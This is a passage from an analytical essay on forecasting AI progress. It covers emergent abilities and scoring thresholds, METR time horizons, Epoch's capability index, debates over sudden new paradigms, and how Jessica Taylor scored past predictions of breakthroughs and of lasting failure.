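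In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues reported sharp jumps in performance as models got larger. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

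Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give either full credit or none. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

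In a hypothetical example, a problem takes ten steps, errors are independent, and each year's model gets a single step right about ten percentage points more often than the last.

| Year | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

On a test of 100 such problems, the models from the first two years would most likely score zero, and those from the next four years would score about 3, 11, 35 and 90. The score rose an average of 8.7 points a year over the first five years, so the 55 points gained in the sixth equal more than six years of progress at that rate. By AI Impacts' formula, this is a discontinuity of about 5.4 years, although the models improved no faster at single steps than before.

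CRTBench's scores for families of five questions can create the same illusion. If errors are independent, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 97% on individual questions would raise family consistency from 33% to 86%. A forecast of a leap in family consistency could therefore come true without any new mechanism inside the network.

Wei and colleagues had thought this explanation incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which do not require a long string of correct steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. But some steep curves come from a change inside the network. In the grokking experiments described earlier, small transformers began to answer new 2-hop questions as they formed a circuit for combining facts.

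All-or-nothing scores are sometimes the ones that matter. A proof fails if even one of its ten steps is invalid, so a mathematician who needs whole proofs would experience the last two years in the table as a real leap. Schaeffer's argument is compatible with that leap, but it implies that someone measuring single steps could have predicted it.

### METR's time horizons

A score capped at 100% measures general progress poorly, because strong models bunch together near the top. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits the kind of logistic curve described earlier to find the task length at which the model succeeds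 half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
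| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), a rate at which the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Progress has clearly been faster than METR's original trend, but 110 days lies between two of the January figures, so it isn't evidence that growth sped up again during 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, had forecast that tenfold growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

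Progress can also speed up without a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

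Models crossed that easy stretch at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR estimates a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Even an unchanged rate of improvement would have looked like an acceleration during those two years. But the easy stretch can't explain the gains that followed, which came on tasks well beyond 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every 113 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

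Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect each model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in these estimates could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If every task really took people 2.3 times as long, every model's horizon would also be 2.3 times as long, and the doubling time would stay the same.

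The choice of tasks has a larger effect. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old set of tasks, instead of 131 with the new one. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also uncertain. As of January, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

### Epoch's capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, and another to the record-setting models that do not. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for the others.

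AI Impacts' approach can express the gain from reasoning models as years of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate. The calculation below compares the scores of OpenAI's first two record-setting reasoning models with the non-reasoning trend line on each model's release date, using the line's exact slope of 6.4 points a year. The ranges reflect Epoch's 90% intervals for each model's score, but not the uncertainty in the trend line.

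| Model | Released | Score | Non-reasoning trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 0.6 (0.1 to 0.8) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.5) |

o1-mini was within the range that Epoch's method would predict for the next ordinary record-setter, while o1 was above it. So there was probably a real jump in general ability, spread over about three months and worth a little more than a year of earlier progress. That is far smaller than the jump on Mystery Blocksworld might suggest. A ten-year discontinuity would have required o1 to score about 198, and the highest score in the whole dataset is 162.5.

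The faster growth that followed the initial jump added more than the jump itself. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been if it had continued. Fewer than 5 of those points came from the initial jump. This fits Grace's finding that a discontinuity often marks the beginning of a faster trend.

Nobody can date the change exactly. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the index began rising faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that METR's time horizons did so in October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. A curve with a jump followed by growth two to three times as fast did best on three of four measures, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. As with the *Great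 Eastern*, the jump looks smaller if the earlier trend was already curving upwards.

Even if the jump was real, it came from several changes rather than one invention. Within the same few months, companies began using more computing power to answer questions, expanded reinforcement learning and trained models to write out long reasoning, so the index can't separate their effects.

### How general was the speed-up?

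The three measures that accelerated mostly concern mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, its data include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

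METR's November tests included work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary work may also be harder than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from Epoch's index and METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks, and some may be impossible, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that it isn't safe to assume a gain on METR's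 tasks means an equal gain everywhere.

There may since have been a second change of pace at one company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that in November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The assessment also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

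### Could a different kind of AI arrive abruptly?

Trends in language models may be a poor guide to a new paradigm, meaning a different basic approach to building AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, makes the most detailed case for a sudden arrival. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence, regarding it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. The same human brain design produced farming, science and rockets, although evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

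Byrnes expects that once an AI with this core seems relevant at all, it will need only about 0 to 30 person-years of research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field. That research would take at most about two years, and the training might need no more than one gaming graphics card. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, assumes that the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

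Byrnes's argument depends on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but has trouble going far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work out language and everything else for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess without human games. It would get little attention until it could do something that language models can't. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before that point, and that a system that can reach human understanding can go beyond it with little extra work.

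Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of the view that AI will improve gradually. He argues that people rarely leave highly profitable leaps unexploited. If a much better kind of AI were within reach, companies with billions of dollars to spend would probably have found it already, or would first build a weaker version and profit from that. On this view, world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

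Byrnes concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs that could have happened much earlier are rare, but gives examples including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that some things are simply hard to find, even if they look elegant afterwards.

The proof in November 2026 gives some support to each side. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so a valuable result can stay undiscovered for a long time. But Claude found the proof after years of steady improvement in language models, which Byrnes had expected to remain ordinary research tools. The prize was also tiny compared with what companies spend on AI.

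Christiano's second objection is that an AI could reach human level while it still lacked some human abilities, because computers can already run faster than brains, copy themselves and use more hardware. Progress would then be gradual, because these advantages would not all arrive at the end. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that takes years to remove and keeps the new AI from superintelligence while still letting it do impressive work. Byrnes can't see what that bottleneck would be.

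Aeroplanes overtook ships suddenly because they had been getting faster for years before they had the range to compete. If a new kind of AI likewise can't compete until it can learn language and do original work, it could already be far ahead of existing systems when it reaches that point. But if companies can sell early versions for simpler jobs, they will probably switch as soon as the new design is slightly better than the old one, and there will be little or no jump. HRM and its successors have so far improved gradually. They solved puzzles first, and a year later their language versions were comparable to ordinary models a few times their size.

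### Does a new paradigm have to be far away?

Sceptics such as LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will need a new paradigm. Some people conclude AGI must be far off. In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion.

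Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. A common form of the rule gives the chance of a change within the next s years as

P(change within s years) = s / (t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. People who expect language models to become AGI give similar timescales, so needing a new paradigm might not delay AGI much. Alexander also expects a new paradigm to spread faster than the transformer did, because companies already have the computers to train large models.

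The rule's weakness is that it uses only the age of the current paradigm, not whether researchers have a promising replacement. Alexander treats its estimate of the waiting time as an upper bound, because there are now many more AI researchers and AI itself may soon speed up their work. The wait could be longer if each advance is harder to find than the last.

### A base rate for landmarks

A different estimate comes from counting past advances. Alexander lists six landmarks on the road to current language models:

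| Date | Landmark |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer and language models |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback |
| 2024 | Chain of thought and more computation at answering time |

Four landmarks in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026 give a rate of 0.25 a year. If landmarks arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

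P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For six months, this is 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12%. The answer changes a great deal with what one counts.

| What counts | Rate per year | Within six months | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two landmarks in the four years from 2022 | 0.50 | 22% | 78% |
| Four landmarks since 2010 | 0.25 | 12% | 53% |
| The same, without the 2010 landmark that starts the period | 0.19 | 9% | 43% |
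| All six since 1950 | 0.08 | 4% | 21% |
| Only a new architecture since 2010 (the transformer) | 0.06 | 3% | 17% |

Removing the 2010 landmark matters because starting the count at a landmark makes the rate look higher. Even with a fixed list, four events are very little data. A true rate anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.64 a year could reasonably have produced four landmarks in 16 years, so the 12% estimate could be as low as 3% or as high as 27%. Lindy's law gives about a 5% chance of an advance as important as the transformer in the next six months.

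A particular kind of landmark is less likely than a landmark of any kind. None of Alexander's six landmarks built rules of inference into a network. If one future landmark in five did, which is generous given that record, the rate would be 0.05 a year and the chance within six months would be about 2.5%. For the forecast to succeed, people would also have to recognize the landmark before the deadline. The transformer's importance became clear only after years of larger models.

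## How have predictions of an imminent breakthrough fared?

The frequency of past landmarks suggests about a 12% chance of another within any six months, and a lower chance of a new architecture. People who publicly predict a breakthrough are usually far more confident. Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, has collected AI predictions every year since 2023 and checked them as their deadlines passed.

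### Unnamed breakthroughs within a year

Around March 2023, a LessWrong writer called "the gears to ascension" predicted that the hard problem of alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, would "hit us like a train in 3 to 12 months". The writer also predicted that "specific capabilities breakthroughs" researchers had sought for the entire history of machine learning would start working at the same time, because there was now a "weak AGI" to apply them to. The deadline for these predictions, March 2024, was the first in Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions*.

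The forecast's writer didn't say what these breakthroughs would be, and neither did anyone else in the discussion, which was about whether alignment would be easy. The writer also expected the work of Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, to become very important. When a reader asked which work, the writer listed some posts, including one on how agents can use logic to cooperate. Nobody asked about the breakthroughs, so outsiders had no specific event to look for by the forecast's deadline.

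In 2024 the writer admitted being "wrong about when" and guessed that the wait would be another "1 to 4 years". The writer also said that "foom", a runaway rise in AI ability, looked "even softer than I thought".

The new window runs from about 2025 to 2028, so it is roughly half over. Reinforcement learning fits the original description well, since researchers had worked on it for decades and it greatly improved reasoning once they applied it to capable language models. But OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, six months after the first deadline and before the second window opened. If the writer meant something like this, the first forecast was a little too early and the second too late. Otherwise, the breakthrough may still be to come.

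The second guess was also much safer. At a rate of four landmarks in 16 years, the chance of at least one was about 17% in the nine months the original forecast covered and about 53% in three years.

Later in 2023, John Pressman made almost the opposite forecast about alignment, giving an 80% chance that within 6 to 12 months most people would consider the problem largely solved or on track to be. Pressman also conceded that the forecast was wrong. Both forecasters had expected a long argument to end within a year, but it continued.

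### A small rival to GPT-4

In July 2025, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post by testingthewaters, made a forecast that was much easier to check. Developers usually train a language model on text in random order and stop adjusting its weights before release, whereas people learn continually from a single stream of experience. The post argued that a neglected line of research was close to reproducing this human way of learning. That research included the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), energy-based models and test-time training, in which a model's internal state is a small network that changes with every input.

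testingthewaters predicted that within six months this research would produce a small model as good as GPT-4 that kept learning and had effectively no limit on its context, the amount of text it can take into account. The formal version gave about a 75% chance that, before 1 February 2026, someone would release a model that met four criteria:

1. It does not adapt an existing transformer or learn by imitating a larger model.
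2. It continues one of the listed designs, or takes inspiration from this line of research.
3. Its language abilities equal or exceed GPT-4's.
4. It has fewer parameters than GPT-4 by at least one or two orders of magnitude, which means at least 10 to 100 times fewer.

The post was mainly about continual learning, but that counted only for bonus points in its formal forecast. A model could therefore have fulfilled the forecast without learning continually.

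The author's confidence came mostly from HRM's efficiency. HRM had beaten o3-mini on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters, which the author estimated to be 3,700 times fewer than o3-mini had. The author argued that even if HRM stopped improving after growing a thousandfold, the result would be a new paradigm. The human brain, which uses about as much power as a light bulb, seemed to prove that such efficient learning was possible.

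Readers questioned both comparisons. One pointed out that AlphaZero, which learned to play Go, had roughly 23 million parameters and an ordinary design, so a small network that masters one kind of puzzle isn't evidence of unusual efficiency. Another replied that the brain saves energy largely because of its hardware. Simulating a brain on current hardware would take an enormous supercomputer, so the brain's low power use is weak evidence that today's learning algorithms are wasteful.

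### How much did the criteria demand?

Another reader thought a much weaker result than the author intended could meet the criteria. GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with just under 180 billion would satisfy the fourth criterion. Ordinary open models with about 70 billion parameters were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4. Existing transformers therefore met the third and fourth criteria, so the forecast depended on what counted as taking "inspiration" from the research. A generous judge might have accepted any model that updated its weights during use, even if nearly all its abilities came from conventional training.

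The reader suggested stricter versions that would have made a correct forecast more impressive. For example, the forecast could have required a model 100 or 1,000 times smaller than GPT-4, or one whose developers used less than 10% of its training computation on fixed, shuffled data.

Even with the loose criteria, one commenter gave the forecast only a 10% chance because they thought six months was too short. Another estimated a chance close to 1% that a new architecture would surpass transformers within two years, though that is harder than matching GPT-4.

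A reader also opened a play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025). Its implied probability was soon 12%, then 9%, and was still 9% in October. Its question was narrower than the post's. The model had to be based primarily on HRM, have fewer than 100 billion parameters, and beat GPT-4 on at least half of the listed benchmarks that developers had used to test both. A model based on test-time training could have satisfied the post but not the market. This difference may explain some of the gap between 75% and 12%, but the commenter who said 10% was answering the post itself.

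Prices this low are also imprecise. At 9%, a trader who bets against the event risks 91 units for months to win 9, so someone who thinks the true chance is 5% has little to gain by correcting the price. The highest bidders did not necessarily believe the forecast either. The largest holder of Yes shares had only offered to buy at 10% and was surprised to end up in that position.

The author, testingthewaters, soon became less confident, after ARC Prize showed that an ordinary transformer did nearly as well as HRM's two modules and GPT-5 performed strongly as an agent. The author wrote that the concrete predictions and a very rapid rise of a new paradigm both seemed less likely now, but gave no new probability and still thought that the research could lead to useful results in unexpected ways.

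### Scoring the forecast

No such model arrived in time. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast false a month before the deadline. The table shows each Brier score and what it would have been if the event had happened.

| Forecast | Probability | Actual score | Score if it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| testingthewaters | 75% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Market, early price | 12% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 |
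| Market, later price | 9% | 0.0081 | 0.8281 |
| No opinion either way | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The 75% forecast scored about 39 times as badly as the 12% one, but that ratio exaggerates how much we can learn from one result. A forecaster who gives events a 75% chance expects a quarter of them not to happen. The market's forecast implied an 88% chance that this event would not happen, and the author's implied a 25% chance, so the outcome favours the market by about 3.5 to 1.

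The base rate is another reason to prefer the market's forecast. The 75% forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 43.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. For the chance to be that high in any six months, breakthroughs of this kind would have to arrive more than once a year. Counting only the transformer since 2010 gives a rate of about one new architecture in 16 years.

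### What came three months late

Sapient released HRM-Text in May 2026, just over three months after the deadline. It fits the post's simplest scenario, in which someone adapts HRM to language and enlarges it. With a billion parameters, it was far smaller than the forecast required, but it was not as good as GPT-4. The next table compares the scores that Wang and colleagues report with OpenAI's 2023 scores for GPT-4.

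| Benchmark | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| DROP (reading and calculation) | 82.2 | 80.9 |

HRM-Text won on one benchmark out of six, so it would probably have failed the market's test even if Sapient had released it in January. Its one win, on DROP, is also doubtful because Wang and colleagues found overlap between the benchmark and the training data. On the questions without overlap, the model scored 81.1, almost level with GPT-4. Mimir, the later model with the same architecture, beat GPT-4's 67% on the programming test HumanEval but scored 19 points below GPT-4 on MMLU.

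Neither result supports the prediction about continual learning. Sapient trained HRM-Text in a single 46-hour run on data collected in advance, and the model's context is limited to 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 words. testingthewaters's prediction that HRM could handle language was off by only a few months. But ten months after the deadline, these models fall short of GPT-4 on general knowledge and don't learn continually as the post described.

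The market's creator also asked a broader question on Manifold, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, which any significant advance beyond the usual transformer by the end of 2026 could satisfy. Diffusion language models would count if they were significantly better than earlier models in some important way. The probability was 39% in September 2025, when the market had only six traders, and 28% by May 2026.

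### Fifteen forecasts

By January 2026, Taylor had recorded outcomes for 15 near-term forecasts from her collections, based on either her own judgment or the forecaster's concession. Eleven were wrong because they expected too much progress or change, and one because it expected too little. Two were partly right and one was right. Forecasts she judged "mostly false", "likely false" or "false, but close" are counted here as wrong.

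The pattern is less surprising once the forecasts are grouped by what they claimed. A failed forecast that something will happen by a certain date always expected too much, while a failed forecast that it won't happen always expected too little.

| Claim | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something will happen by the deadline | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Something will not happen by the deadline | 1 | 1 | 1 |

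The imbalance between 11 overestimates and one underestimate therefore comes partly from having 12 forecasts of the first kind and only three of the second. Those three are Taylor's own forecast about a word puzzle and two by Gary Marcus. None of the 12 predicted changes fully happened on time, which is a more useful result than the imbalance. Jack Gallagher came closest with his prediction that most people would stop using Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. An alternative called Muon did become popular, and the developers of some leading open models used it.

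Only three of the 12 forecasters gave a probability. Pressman said 80%, testingthewaters said 75%, and Aidan McLaughlin, whose forecast about mathematics appears below, said 60%. Their Brier scores average 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50% each time.

Some verdicts are debatable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't consider the number of lines a useful measure, but Amodei's words could refer to the number of lines. Miles Brundage expected AI in 2025 to be capable of causing a very serious incident. No such incident occurred, but that doesn't prove that no system was capable of causing one. Even if both forecasts were right, nine of the 12 would still have been wrong.

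### Who gets into the collection

Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. People who expect an uneventful six months have little reason to say so, and few would read it if they did. She found most of the 2024 predictions by browsing X, where bold claims spread easily. Her tally is therefore good evidence about prominent claims of an imminent breakthrough, but not about forecasters in general.

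Readers of Taylor's first collection complained that it left out the many people who had confidently said that AGI was not coming soon, or that progress would slow for lack of data. One commenter knew several distinguished experts who gave AGI less than a 1% chance by 2027. Taylor replied that such forecasts didn't stand out because she saw a long wait as the default assumption, and she asked for specific examples. She then added several, including Ted Sanders's forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

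The critic answered, correctly, that a probability below 1% is just as testable as a prediction that AGI will come. But the two kinds of forecast take different amounts of time to test. A claim that something will happen within a year can fail after a year, while Sanders's forecast could fail at any time but cannot succeed until 2043. Any collection of forecasts judged after two or three years will therefore contain many failed predictions of rapid change and few successful predictions of slow change, even if it began with equal numbers of each.

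Some underestimates are missing from the tally. One commenter had given a set of AI developments a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2024, and was "extremely surprised" that they had all happened by the end of 2023. Brian Chau, whom Taylor added to the list as a sceptic, said in 2023 that AI progress was slowing or close to it. METR's measurements have since shown it speeding up. Chau's claim had no deadline, so it is not among the 15.

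### The wrong date or the wrong idea

A forecast can miss its deadline because progress took slightly longer than expected or because the forecaster misunderstood what was possible. In 2024, McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.36, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

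Less than 11 months after the deadline, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. McLaughlin was wrong about the date and the company, but right that a language model trained to reason could soon solve such a problem. The proof also showed that a more cautious forecast was wrong. Vlad Tenev, co-founder of the mathematical AI company Harmonic, had said in 2024 that people and AI would solve such a problem together in 2028.

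Another forecast from 2024 looks similar. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that Taelin's company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, as competently as Taelin could. HOC did not manage it, but the ability Taelin described arrived at another company less than a year later, when Claude helped produce the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

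A forecast with a single deadline gets the same Brier score whether the event comes 11 months late or a century late. Asking for probabilities at several dates would reveal the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster had given an AI solution to a Millennium problem a 60% chance by the end of 2025 and 85% by the end of 2026, while a sceptic had said 5% and 10%. For 2025, the sceptic scores 0.0025 and the first forecaster 0.36. For 2026, the sceptic scores 0.81 and the first forecaster about 0.02. The first forecaster does better on average, with 0.19 against 0.41.

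A forecast that narrowly misses its deadline should still count as a miss when someone has to act by that deadline, and not every failed forecast is merely early. In 2025 the X user @kimmonismus predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs if it improved for six more months. More than a year after that deadline, nothing close to this has happened. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. During 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". A forecaster who keeps moving the date may eventually be right, but the earlier forecasts will not have helped anyone judge when the breakthrough would come.

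The forecasts in Taylor's 2025 collection that extended a measured trend have done better so far. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models could work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. METR measured a time horizon of more than five hours in November 2025, and at the recent rate of growth models would have passed eight hours within about two months. Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would bring them to two weeks of work around the start of 2028. They have been doubling about every 110 days. They stood at 27 hours in November 2026 and, at that pace, would reach two 40-hour weeks by about May 2027.

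## How have predictions of lasting failure fared?

Some forecasters have named a task that language models couldn't do and predicted that they would still fail at it years later, or always. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) reports that as recently as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". A forecast of failure stays right until models gain the ability, so a sceptic who picks a short deadline will usually be right. These forecasts are most informative when someone else expected models to succeed at the same task.

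### Coloured stones

Around the start of 2024, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano argued in the comments on *2023 in AI predictions* about puzzles that a person can solve in a few minutes. The solver must arrange stones of six colours in a small grid so that they meet several conditions. Taylor had eight such puzzles and kept seven offline so that their answers could not end up in training data.

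In one puzzle, the solver must fill a 3 × 3 grid from six available colours so that exactly one row and exactly one column are a single colour. Every other row and column must contain three different colours, and the four corners must all differ. If the single-colour row were at the top or bottom, two corners would match, so it has to be the middle row. For the same reason, the single-colour column has to be the middle one, and the two form a cross of one colour. The corners then need four different colours, none of them the colour of the cross. That leaves 6 × (5 × 4 × 3 × 2) = 720 solutions among 6⁹, or about 10 million, possible grids. A random guess would succeed about once in 14,000 tries, but someone who notices the cross only has to choose five different colours, one for the cross and four for the corners.

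GPT-4 had trouble with the corners. In one attempt it gave them the letters A, A, A and B and called them distinct, then fixed the mistake when Christiano pointed it out. Christiano thought better prompting and fine-tuning would remove the need for such help. He gave a 70% chance that a language-model agent would solve a related 4 × 4 puzzle of his own by the end of 2024, and was willing to use hidden puzzles of similar difficulty instead. Taylor thought the best model would probably solve fewer than four of her eight puzzles.

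OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and it solved seven of the puzzles. For the 3 × 3 puzzle, it put red, black and green in the top row, three black stones in the middle row, and white, black and yellow in the bottom row. Another puzzle required every stone diagonal to a black one to be black too, and no two neighbours in a row or column could share a colour. One black stone then forces half of the grid to be black, like the dark squares of a chessboard, and o1 found that pattern.

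o1's one failure involved an ambiguous word. Taylor had asked for colours that "alternate" around the edge of a grid, and o1 went through all six colours in order, twice. She had meant something stricter, but o1 also got it wrong after she clarified.

Taylor conceded that Christiano had been right. If the eight puzzles are treated as substitutes for his own, his 70% forecast has a Brier score of 0.09. Taylor had given no probability, but she had said in advance that if she was wrong, she would conclude that short-term progress was perhaps 1.6 times as fast as she had thought. Her long-term view depended less on these puzzles because she expected AGI to require several technologies besides language models.

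She also doubted that an AI would manage a harder task by 2033, which was to finish the video game *Ocarina of Time* with less than 100 hours of practice on Zelda games and no guides or game-specific help. Christiano expected it to happen by then, and guessed that a serious engineering effort would have about a 25% chance of succeeding within two years.

### Composing facts without writing

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao hypothesized that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned this into two questions about what models could do by 2026. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gao asked people not to post the answers, since models might learn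 them. A similar question, which asks for the sum of gold's atomic number and Einstein's age at death, has the answer 79 + 76 = 155.

Gao opened a prediction market on the easier question, Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*. Its rules require the model to be recognizably a transformer and to answer without written working. Developers can't train it on combinations of unrelated facts like these, and testers can't put worked examples of them in the prompt, though they can use other kinds of prompting. The answer must be right at temperature 0, the setting at which software always picks the most probable token.

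The Manifold market's probability of success fell from 64% to 49% as total trading rose from 35,000 to 36,000 units of play money. It was 90% in mid-December 2025, after Ryan Greenblatt posted new results and bought Yes shares.

Greenblatt tested LLMs on Gao's questions and about 300 similar ones of each type. The table gives the main accuracies from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*.

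| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's easier question | 100% (128 of 128) | 100% (128 of 128) |
| Similar sums of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's harder question | 0% (0 of 128) | About 80% |
| Similar questions about elements | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to Yes, but the resolution depends partly on the ban on examples. Greenblatt's prompts for Gemini included 20 examples, mainly because it tended to reason before answering without them, and Greenblatt acknowledged that the market probably didn't allow this. On the harder question, a longer opening to Gemini's reply also stopped the reasoning, without any examples. Temperature was also a problem, because at 0 Gemini always reasoned under Greenblatt's prompt, which made the test invalid. At 0.3, it gave the right answer 8 times out of 8.

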